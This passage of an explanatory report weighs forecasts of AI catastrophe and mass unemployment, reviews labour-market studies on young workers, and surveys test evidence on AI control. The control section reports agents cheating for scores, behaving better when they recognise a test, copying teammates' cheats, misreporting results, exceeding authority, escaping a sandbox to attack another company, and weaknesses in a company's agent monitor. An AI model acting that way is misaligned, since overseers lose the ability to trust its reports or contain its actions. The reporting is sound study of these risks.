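After rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15% by 2100, so AI accounts for most of the danger. The experts thought smaller disasters were far more likely, giving a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. Some forecasters expected such events to prompt protective rules before anything worse could happen.

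None of these surveys isolates the likelihood of loss of control. A terrorist group could cause the catastrophe in the question by using AI to make a biological weapon, even if people kept full control of the AI. A bloodless takeover or a slow loss of human influence would not count as that catastrophe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is.

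### Estimates from people inside AI companies

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, responded by putting the risk of AI wiping out humanity in the coming ten years at above 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that the estimate assumed a lack of proper safeguards and that Hubinger described current risks as low.

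Others have given higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50% with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes older estimates of 20% from Yoshua Bengio in 2023 and 10–25% from Amodei, both for catastrophes that need not involve extinction.

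Converting these estimates to a constant yearly risk makes them easier to compare, although the real risk would hardly stay constant. Hubinger's 10% in ten years is about 1% a year. Williams's 70% in three years is about 33% a year. The panel's 5% by 2050 after rapid progress is about 0.2% a year, for a catastrophe that could kill as few as 10% of people. Differences in wording cannot explain a gap this large.

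People at AI companies see unreleased systems and internal tests, so their opinions deserve some weight. But they have no published forecasting record, and reporters have little reason to write about a researcher who puts the risk at 0.1%. A collection of quoted estimates will therefore overrepresent high numbers, even if everyone quoted is sincere.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027

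The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human team without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

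The biggest reason for the change was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave this a less than 4% chance of happening by November. Their August forecasts, in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had hardly changed.

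They then extrapolated in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate, gives a date between July and September 2027. Extending what staff report about their own productivity gives mid-2028. Restricting their main model to runs that match the new speed gives February 2027. These estimates roughly agree, but they are not independent evidence, because most of the methods depend on how fast AI is improving at one company.

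The group's record is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to 75%. They now think the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. They deserve credit for checking, but their forecast has changed this much in three months, so it could easily change again.

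They give probabilities for what AI will be able to do, but not for mass unemployment or loss of control. AI that could do all office work in 2027 might take years to reach most offices. They do say that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and for that reason they want AI development paused or made much slower.

### Probabilities for the five worlds

On Metaculus, 245 forecasters together gave 29.9% to Futurama, 26.3% to AI-Dystopia, 18.3% to Singularia, and the remaining 25.5% to AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse combined. The question opened in January 2024 and resolves in 2050.

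The 26.3% for AI-Dystopia is not the chance of mass unemployment, since a forecaster might choose this world mainly for its surveillance or inequality. The chance of a world without much paid work could well be higher if Singularia is included. If Paperclipalypse happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, so someone who cared only about their Metaculus score would have no reason to give it an honest probability.

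### Why the forecasts cannot be ranked

The main forecasts differ in nearly every respect:

| Source | Outcome | Who answered | Horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues | Level of participation or unemployment | Economists and three other groups | 2030 and 2050 | Three speeds of AI progress, or none |
| AI Impacts | Extinction or severe disempowerment | AI researchers in 2023 | None, or 100 years | Varies by version |
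| Forecasting Research Institute | Deaths of over 10% of people | AI experts and two other groups | 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Slow or rapid progress |
| Tom's Hardware | Death of all humans | Evan Hubinger | Ten years | Lack of proper safeguards |
| Metaculus | One of five worlds | Volunteer forecasters | 2050 | None |

The headline employment forecast of 55% participation is the expected level of an indicator, while the extinction forecasts are probabilities of an event, so they can't be compared directly. The closest to a fair comparison is between extreme outcomes by 2050 after rapid AI progress. In the economists' pooled forecasts, participation has about a 14% chance of falling below 45%, while the median AI expert gives a 5% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity.

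The two numbers are hard to compare because different people produced them, months apart. Participation could also fall below 45% because people had become rich enough to stop working, which would not be mass unemployment. Even if a collapse in employment were almost three times as likely as loss of control, loss of control could still be the greater risk, because it would be so much worse.

There appears to be no published forecast in which the same people estimate the chance of mass unemployment, of loss of control, and of both together. If the separate estimates of 14% and 5% were both correct, the chance of both happening could be anywhere from zero to 5%, and the chance of at least one from 14% to 19%. Readers therefore cannot tell from these estimates whether one risk makes the other more likely.

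*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes nearest to comparing the two risks. It reports a Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks on one scale. According to MIT FutureTech, the experts divided 100 points for each risk among five levels of harm by 2030. Even with practical safety measures in place, they gave five risks a more than 10% chance of being catastrophic, including "inequality & unemployment" and "dangerous capabilities".

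However, "catastrophic" could mean either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. If 10 million people lost jobs paying $50,000 a year, they would lose $500 billion a year, five times the threshold. A labour market slump can therefore fall in the same category as human extinction. The experts also rated each risk separately, so their answers do not show how often they expected two to occur together.

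The employment forecasts may also assume, without saying so, that loss of control over superintelligence will not wipe out humanity or the United States by 2050, since there would then be no participation rate to forecast. Some economists mentioned existential risk in their reasons, but a small chance of extinction would hardly change the median forecast.

### What faster progress does to the forecasts

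All the surveys ended before METR published its estimate in November 2026. The 14% chance that economists gave to rapid progress by 2030 now looks low if Lifland and colleagues are even roughly right. However, the rapid scenario also requires very good robots, which their forecast for white-collar work does not.

The conditional forecasts should hold up better than the overall ones, because they already assume a certain speed of progress. If the chance of the rapid scenario rose from 14% to 50% and nothing else changed, the economists' overall forecast for participation in 2050 would fall from 58.3% to about 56.9%. The same change would raise the AI experts' chance of a catastrophe by 2050 from about 1.6% to 3%, if every other scenario is treated as slow. This calculation is crude, since it treats medians as averages, but it shows that faster progress alone would not make either group predict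 near-certain disaster.

Both scenario surveys describe AI in 2030, and participants who expected rapid progress could imagine several years in which companies, voters and regulators would adjust. Forecasters on the catastrophe panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. If the abilities in the rapid scenario arrived in 2027, the same experts might raise their conditional forecasts of catastrophe. The effect on employment is less clear, because more capable AI would threaten more jobs, but companies would have had less time to adopt it.

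## What labour-market data show so far

Researchers can already look for signs of AI's effects in employment records. These records don't show why an employer didn't hire someone, so researchers have to infer whether AI was the cause.

Researchers start by scoring occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do or speed up. O*NET, a database from the US Labor Department, lists the tasks that make up each occupation. For a widely used set of scores from 2024, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. Bookkeepers and receptionists score high, and construction workers score low. Researchers then compare employment in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

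The comparison only works if both groups would have followed similar trends without AI. But high-scoring occupations are mostly office jobs, so anything else that hurt office work after 2022 will look like an effect of AI. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022. Technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic and were cutting back. Remote work had spread, and graduates entering the job market had spent part of their education in lockdown.

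### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. The study ranks occupations by exposure and divides them into fifths.

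The headline finding is that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in other occupations. Employment in the exposed occupations itself fell by 11%. For every 100 young people working in each group in November 2022, there were 89 in the exposed occupations and 110 in the others by June 2026. The shortfall is 21 out of 110, or 19%, and almost half of it comes from growth in the other occupations. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

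Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. People aged 22 to 25 hold less than a tenth of the jobs in the sample, and 57% of those jobs were in the exposed occupations. So if AI had caused the entire gap, the loss would be little more than 1% of all the jobs in the sample, which matters a great deal to people leaving university but is far from mass unemployment.

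Employers created the gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Young workers also left their jobs less often than before, and departures fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. Base pay hardly changed. This is the reverse of the economic models in which pay collapses while everyone keeps working, presumably because employers find it easier to stop hiring than to cut salaries. However, base pay excludes bonuses and shares, so the data could miss some of the adjustment.

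The best evidence that AI is involved comes from Anthropic's data on which tasks people give its Claude models, and whether Claude does the task for them or helps them do it. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where Claude mostly does the task. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations one standard deviation higher on this measure, and the difference shrinks steadily with age. Where people mostly use Claude for help, employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern.

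### Rival explanations for the gap

Iscenko and Millet (2026) think the diagnosis is flawed. They were responding to an earlier version of the ADP study, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues credit them with suggesting a test of interest rates. The revised study adjusts for several rival explanations. The table uses a sample of firms that goes back to 2018 and shows how far employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind growth in the least exposed fifth. The intervals are approximate and calculated from the study's standard errors.

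| Adjusted for | Difference in growth (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap, because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. If anything, higher rates should have hurt these less exposed occupations more. But the measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. Over-hiring doesn't explain the gap either. The gap is essentially the same size when computer occupations are excluded and only slightly smaller when technology companies are.

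Education is a more serious problem, since adjusting for it halves the gap. If employers are avoiding recent graduates because the pandemic disrupted their education, the adjustment is correct and AI's effect is much smaller than the headline figure. If AI is particularly good at what people learn from textbooks, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two estimates as a range. Education can't be the whole explanation, because in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, employment still fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed.

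The timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline to ChatGPT. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, then lost ground before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the boom had fully unwound by November 2022, and that the relative decline since then has taken exposed jobs about 17 points below their pre-pandemic position. This is a good answer to the idea that exposed jobs were only returning to normal, but it doesn't explain why the decline started so early. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, cites other studies that found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain "beginning in 2022". ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year, and few companies could have reorganised their recruitment around it by then.

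Lambert and Schindler, in *The Broken Ladder*, attribute the decline in junior hiring to remote work rather than AI. According to HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*, they analysed 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in four English-speaking countries between 2017 and 2025. AI and remote work each appear to predict a decline in junior hiring, because many of the same jobs are suited to both. When Lambert and Schindler separated the two, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI largely disappeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replicated their method as closely as possible with the ADP payroll data and still found an effect of AI. The results probably differ because Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and judge who is junior by job title, while the ADP records contain workers' ages.

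The gap may also be smaller outside ADP's clients, who tend to be larger firms with more exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the ADP sample grew 13 points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones. In the American Community Survey, which covers the whole country, the difference was 2 points, which is within the survey's margin of error. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, with a gap of more than 20 points in each. They disagree about education, health and public administration, where the national survey shows exposed jobs growing faster. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explains part of the discrepancy, but young people who would have joined a large company may also be finding similar work elsewhere.

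The ADP study is good evidence that young office workers at many American firms are faring worse, and moderate evidence that AI is one of the causes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and say no single study can settle the question.

### France and Canada

The French Treasury (DG Trésor) concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms have made only modest use of AI. But it also reports an apparent slowdown in the employment of young workers, which could be linked to AI.

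A slowdown in hiring young people can be hard to see in total employment. A firm with 100 employees might usually hire ten people a year, three of them young. If it hires one fewer young person, its hiring of young people falls by a third, but its headcount after a year is only 1% lower than it would have been. Normal business fluctuations would easily hide a change that small.

According to DG Trésor, the first French redundancies attributable to AI are mainly in finance and IT, but companies sometimes blame AI for redundancies they wanted for other reasons. Chief executives would rather tell investors about automation than about falling sales, so announcements of AI layoffs are weak evidence that AI is replacing workers.

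Canadian data give less support to the idea that AI is to blame. The Statistics Canada study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Growth was weaker for workers under 30, as Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce* reports, but it was also weaker for people without a bachelor's degree. If AI were mainly replacing graduates in offices, one would expect growth to be weaker for people with degrees.

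A later Statistics Canada study, which Canadian media reported in November 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. MoneySense covered it under the headline *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so at least part of the decline must have another cause.

Unemployment among Canadians aged 15 to 19 had passed 20% by the middle of the year, according to *Weak Hiring, Not Layoffs, Behind Canada's Youth Unemployment Surge* (2026) by CSLS, an Ottawa research centre that studies living standards. Its full report (CSLS, 2026) notes that many young workers are cashiers and shelf stockers. Chatbots can't do physical work such as stocking shelves, so the group with the worst unemployment is not the group that current AI threatens most. CSLS finds that the weak economy is an important cause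 but doesn't fully explain what has happened to teenagers since mid-2024.

Weak hiring without more layoffs has appeared in both Canada and the United States, in jobs that AI affects and in jobs that it doesn't. When companies of every kind stop hiring, people without a job suffer most, and many of them are young. Anyone looking only at youth unemployment could easily mistake the effects of this hiring slowdown for those of automation.

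### Amodei's forecast and McCrory's data

Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the most prominent prediction of white-collar job losses in May 2025, when he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, compares this prediction with a July 2026 essay by the company's economist Peter McCrory.

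McCrory summarised 18 months of Anthropic's research and wrote that he and his colleagues saw no significant impact of AI on the American labour market. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, and there were about as many vacancies as unemployed people. Employment of people in their prime working years was close to its highest level in decades, so the low unemployment rate was not the result of many people in that age group giving up looking for work. He also found that unemployment had not risen among workers in jobs with many tasks that people use Claude to automate, relative to other workers.

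That finding and the ADP study's can both be right, because they measure different things. The official American survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so it does not count a graduate who has never worked as an unemployed programmer, even one who has applied for fifty programming jobs. If employers are hiring fewer beginners and keeping everyone else, the payroll records will show a gap between beginners and other workers while unemployment in exposed occupations stays the same. McCrory's comparison is good evidence against a wave of dismissals, but it probably would not reveal a shortage of first jobs.

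Amodei's range of one to five years runs from May 2026 to May 2030. Its earliest date has passed without any sign of 10% unemployment, and by December 2026 about 30% of the five years had gone. These are the two parts of the forecast beside the nearest available figures:

| Forecast in May 2025 | By when | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment of 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | 4.2% in June 2026 |
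| Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone | May 2026 to May 2030 | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs down 11% since November 2022 |

The figure for young workers is only roughly comparable to Amodei's forecast, since some exposed jobs are not white-collar and AI may not have caused the whole decline. The gap between young workers and their peers widened by four points in the eleven months to June 2026. At that pace it would reach about 36% by May 2030, which would be very bad but still less than the half that Amodei forecast. The effect would have to accelerate for his forecast to come true.

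A sharp rise in unemployment by 2030 is still possible. American unemployment went from 5% to 10% in less than two years after December 2007, though a financial crisis caused that rise. McCrory doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably, but his forecast covers only a year, so he and Amodei could both be right if the increase starts after July 2027. Amodei also said only what AI "could" do, so a healthy labour market in 2030 would not strictly prove him wrong.

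Amodei has also changed his emphasis several times. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned of a lasting underclass. In May he appealed to the Jevons paradox, the observation that total demand for something may rise when it becomes cheaper. He argued that if AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill the working day, and people produce ten times as much. A month later he said lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology. It is hard to tell what he would now count as a failed prediction.

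### How well displaced workers adapt

The harm also depends on what happens to people after AI takes their work. The British government's scenarios assume that half find new jobs. There is little direct evidence on whether that share is too high or too low, because AI has displaced few people so far.

Manning and Aguirre (2026), as described in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, study which groups and places in the United States are most exposed to AI and which are more likely to adapt if they lose jobs to it. The distinction is useful because an exposure score measures only what AI might do to a job. A software developer with savings and several possible employers nearby is in much less danger than a filing clerk in a small town with neither, even if AI could do the same share of their work. But these are estimates of how people would manage in future, not observations of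 how displaced workers have managed.

In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the job losses among young Americans, but total employment in the age group still fell by about 2%. In occupations with few graduates, the gap between more and less exposed jobs extends to workers up to age 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take this as a sign that experience protects people without degrees less than it protects graduates.

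The Bank of Canada found that since 2019, unemployed people have had more difficulty finding jobs in highly exposed occupations than in others, while workers have lost or left jobs at about the same rate in both. The comparison starts three years before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't be responsible for all of the difference. Still, the finding shows why a low unemployment rate may be a poor guide to how well people would adapt. When firms neither dismiss nor hire, people with jobs are secure, but anyone who did lose a job to AI would struggle to find another. Canadian unemployment fell to 6.5% in June 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canadian youth found more work in June. Here’s which sectors are hiring* (2026), so conditions there may have begun to improve.

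### A slow start or a false alarm

Small effects so far are what one would expect either if AI were going to change employment greatly but slowly or if fears of mass unemployment were mistaken. Later data should show which is the case.

If the gap among young workers is a false alarm, it would stop growing and then close once firms started hiring again, even though AI kept improving. If it is the slow start of mass unemployment, it would persist through a recovery and spread to older workers, and firms would eventually begin dismissing people. It should also appear clearly in national surveys, not only in one company's records.

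There are faint signs that AI is slowly starting to affect employment. Among workers aged 26 to 30, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI grew 5 to 7 percentage points less than in the least exposed, depending on the sample, though only the larger estimate is statistically significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most, and by less in the states where they use it least. But these states may differ in many other ways, including how badly the slump in technology hiring affected them.

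Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't has the same weakness. In a survey of euro-area companies, the Banque de France (2026) found that manufacturing and service firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth. AI might be helping them expand, or expanding firms might have more money to spend on AI. A convincing study would need firms that adopted AI for reasons unrelated to their prospects, and those are hard to find.

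Adoption figures can help show whether AI's main effect on jobs is still to come. Genre and Parpais (2026) report on about 7,000 French firms that the Banque de France surveyed in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, but mainly in support functions, and only 31% of the firms using it had seen productivity gains. Firms expect larger gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment. A firm that has gained nothing from AI has little reason to employ fewer people because of it, so the absence of large job losses in 2026 is weak evidence about what will happen once the tools work well. If most firms report large productivity gains by 2029 and employment still hasn't suffered, that will be much better evidence that the warnings of mass unemployment were a false alarm.

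### Why AGI could be different

None of these studies observed AI that can do nearly all cognitive work. McCrory attributes the labour market's calm mainly to AI's "stubbornly jagged" abilities. Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the O*NET database, and complex work still needs people to direct the system and catch its mistakes. AGI, by definition, would lack most of those gaps, so his explanation would no longer apply when the worry about mass unemployment is most serious.

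The last 10% of a job, in Amodei's remark, can likewise expand only while AI is unable to do it. In the ten-task example from the economic models, wages rise as machines learn the first seven tasks, then fall by 70% when machines learn the eighth. An economist with data only up to the seventh task would correctly find that automation had been good for workers so far.

Exposure studies would also become less useful if AI could do nearly all cognitive work, because they need a comparison group of less exposed jobs. Only physical and personal jobs would be left in that group, and displaced office workers would compete for them. Wages and vacancies would then fall in both groups, and the gap between the groups could shrink while workers in general became worse off.

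Alarming results are no more reliable than reassuring ones as a guide to AGI's effects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that current AI mostly replaces knowledge that people can write down and teach, and that it complements what people learn from experience. If so, the employment gap among 22- to 25-year-olds might stop growing once AI has taken over the work that relies on teachable knowledge. Whether older workers are affected next would depend on whether AI can also learn what they know from experience.

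## What tests and company disclosures show about control of AI systems

Official statistics would record mass unemployment within months, but no office counts failures to control AI, so evidence about them comes mostly from staged tests and what AI companies choose to publish. Researchers have plenty of data on whether training gives AI systems the goals their developers intend, less on how quickly AI is speeding up AI research, and hardly any on whether a system could resist people determined to shut it down.

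### How often agents cheat

The behaviour that researchers measure most is reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to get a good score instead of doing the job properly. On 1 December 2026 a security startup launched a public ranking of it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
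|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences among the leaders may be partly due to chance. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for chance to explain.

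Gray Swan classifies this test under loss of control, but the misbehaviour is mostly more mundane. In an example that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it. A human employee might do the same out of haste. Nothing suggests that anyone would have had trouble stopping the agent.

Cheating is better evidence for an earlier step in the argument, that training does not reliably give a system the goals its developers want. Developers reward agents for passing checks, and some agents evidently learn to pass them by whatever means work. Faisal also cites Anthropic research from August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But developers can apparently reduce cheating a great deal. In the table, the rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus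 5 to 4.1% for its successor, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training always falls far short of what developers intend.

Models behaved worse in tests of hacking skills. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, set leading models cybersecurity exercises and counted it as cheating if they went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models cheated without being prompted to, and that most would not admit it when asked. The Decoder describes two models that cheated despite recognising the rules: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview treated its own exceptions as acceptable.

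All these rates depend on how evaluators detect and define cheating. AISI used another AI system to look for cheating, and warns that this monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the American standards institute, similarly cautions that its figures reflect what its detection tool found. Some cases are also hard to classify. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an agent that tried to read the answers to a programming contest when there were no answers to read. METR counted this as cheating, but wasn't sure that it was.

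One remedy is to plant shortcuts whose use a computer can detect, as *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does in a set of programming tasks. This makes the count more reliable, but real work will contain shortcuts that no researcher has planted.

### Good goals or good behaviour under test

A model might cheat rarely because it has no inclination to cheat, or because it detects that it is being watched. A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 gives some reason to worry about the second explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher who posts as peralice (2026) took a task on which the model often cheated and told it, in one added sentence, that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%.

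This could badly distort test results. Suppose a model cheats on 34% of the tasks it classes as real and 7% of those it classes as tests. If it correctly identifies nine out of ten tests, researchers will measure a rate of about 10% (0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 34%), less than a third of the rate in real use. As models get better at identifying tests, the measured rate will fall even if their behaviour in real use doesn't change.

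The experiment took only a couple of days and covered a single task and one change of wording, which peralice picked as the most telling from an earlier set of experiments. The added sentence might also have worked as a hint that good behaviour was wanted, in which case the model was following an instruction rather than performing for the test. The contrast with Fable 5.1 is still striking, and shows that knowledge of a test can now change a leading model's behaviour.

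On the same researcher's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 appeared to cheat so rarely that the runs marked as cheating looked like mistakes by the automatic grader. Closer inspection showed that the grader was right and that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. Someone who read only the model's account of its work would have been misled. The average cheating rate on this benchmark was about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5, whereas Gray Swan's figure for both models was 4.1%. A model's cheating rate on one set of tasks is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another.

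Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, deliberately or by accident. This prevents a model from memorising the answers, but the model could still recognise that a scenario looks like a test.

AI agents also behave differently in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had succeeded, 94% of agents cheated, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. The effect carried over to new tasks with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen none.

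When a cheat is accepted, an agent could reasonably conclude that the rules allow it, so the 94% may overstate how willing agents are to misbehave. That excuse is weaker when the cheat is rejected. In any case, a company that tests agents one at a time and then deploys them in teams of hundreds has not tested how they behave together. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

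### Agents that exceed their authority

According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 escaped their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

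The agents apparently broke into another company to get a better score. The break-in is a small example of the coffee-fetching problem, in which a harmless goal gives a system a reason to do harmful things to achieve it. It is good evidence that agents will work around obstacles to finish a task, but not that they have lasting aims beyond the task. It was probably a "deviation" on Stix and colleagues' scale, meaning that it was harmful but fairly easy to contain. It also resembles the minor escape in CFG's Diplomacy scenario.

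In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents in a British safety evaluation had taken unauthorised actions online. AISI investigated and found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI then tested OpenAI's next flagship model in a fully simulated environment. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model exceeded its authority more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The testers had switched off the safeguards designed to block such actions, so the result measures what the model attempts rather than what a user would encounter. Still, it suggests that newer models do not always behave better. According to The Decoder, AISI has also warned that harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stays constant, because more capable models may find methods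 that are more damaging and harder to detect.

There is much less evidence that AI can successfully resist correction. METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both overreached and deceived someone, and five in which it took steps that might have fooled the user even on closer review. The agent did not effectively disable its monitors or erase the evidence from its logs in any of these cases. Some incidents came close in severity to what an agent would need to set up a minimal rogue operation, but keeping one running against a determined effort to shut it down was well beyond anything METR had observed. This is the strongest evidence that current systems cannot yet cause loss of control in the strict sense.

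The evidence on how well companies monitor their AI systems is less reassuring. METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every incident "if applied". METR and the research group Redwood spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found some. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected the system in use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), but METR has not verified this.

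Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving in ordinary use, mostly from programmers' forums. An AI classifier rated about 79% of them as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. The most common complaint, in 43% of reports, was overeagerness, meaning that agents did more than anyone had asked. The reports show that misbehavior isn't limited to contrived tests, but they are unverified, and they can't show how often agents misbehave because nobody knows how many tasks went well.

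### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, attributed the decision to two ways in which the model was worse than its predecessor (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Wall Street Journal). It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. It was also better than earlier models at completing difficult tasks without help.

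A model can therefore become more capable while behaving worse, which is roughly what the argument for loss of control predicts. But the episode also counts against a fatalistic version of that argument, because OpenAI found the problem in testing while people were still in charge, and gave up a product as a result. Losing the product makes the company's admission more credible than a reassuring statement would be, since OpenAI had little to gain by inventing faults in its own model.

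The setback was limited, however. GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks later and immediately ranked first on Gray Swan's list. OpenAI may have fixed the underlying fault, or it may have trained a model that is just better at passing alignment tests. Gray Swan's result supports the first explanation, because OpenAI did not write those tests, but it does not rule out the second. Dishonesty about a finished task is also much easier to catch than a plan to behave well until some later opportunity, so success in reducing such dishonesty is weak evidence of success in preventing such a plan.

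### How fast AI is speeding up research at Anthropic

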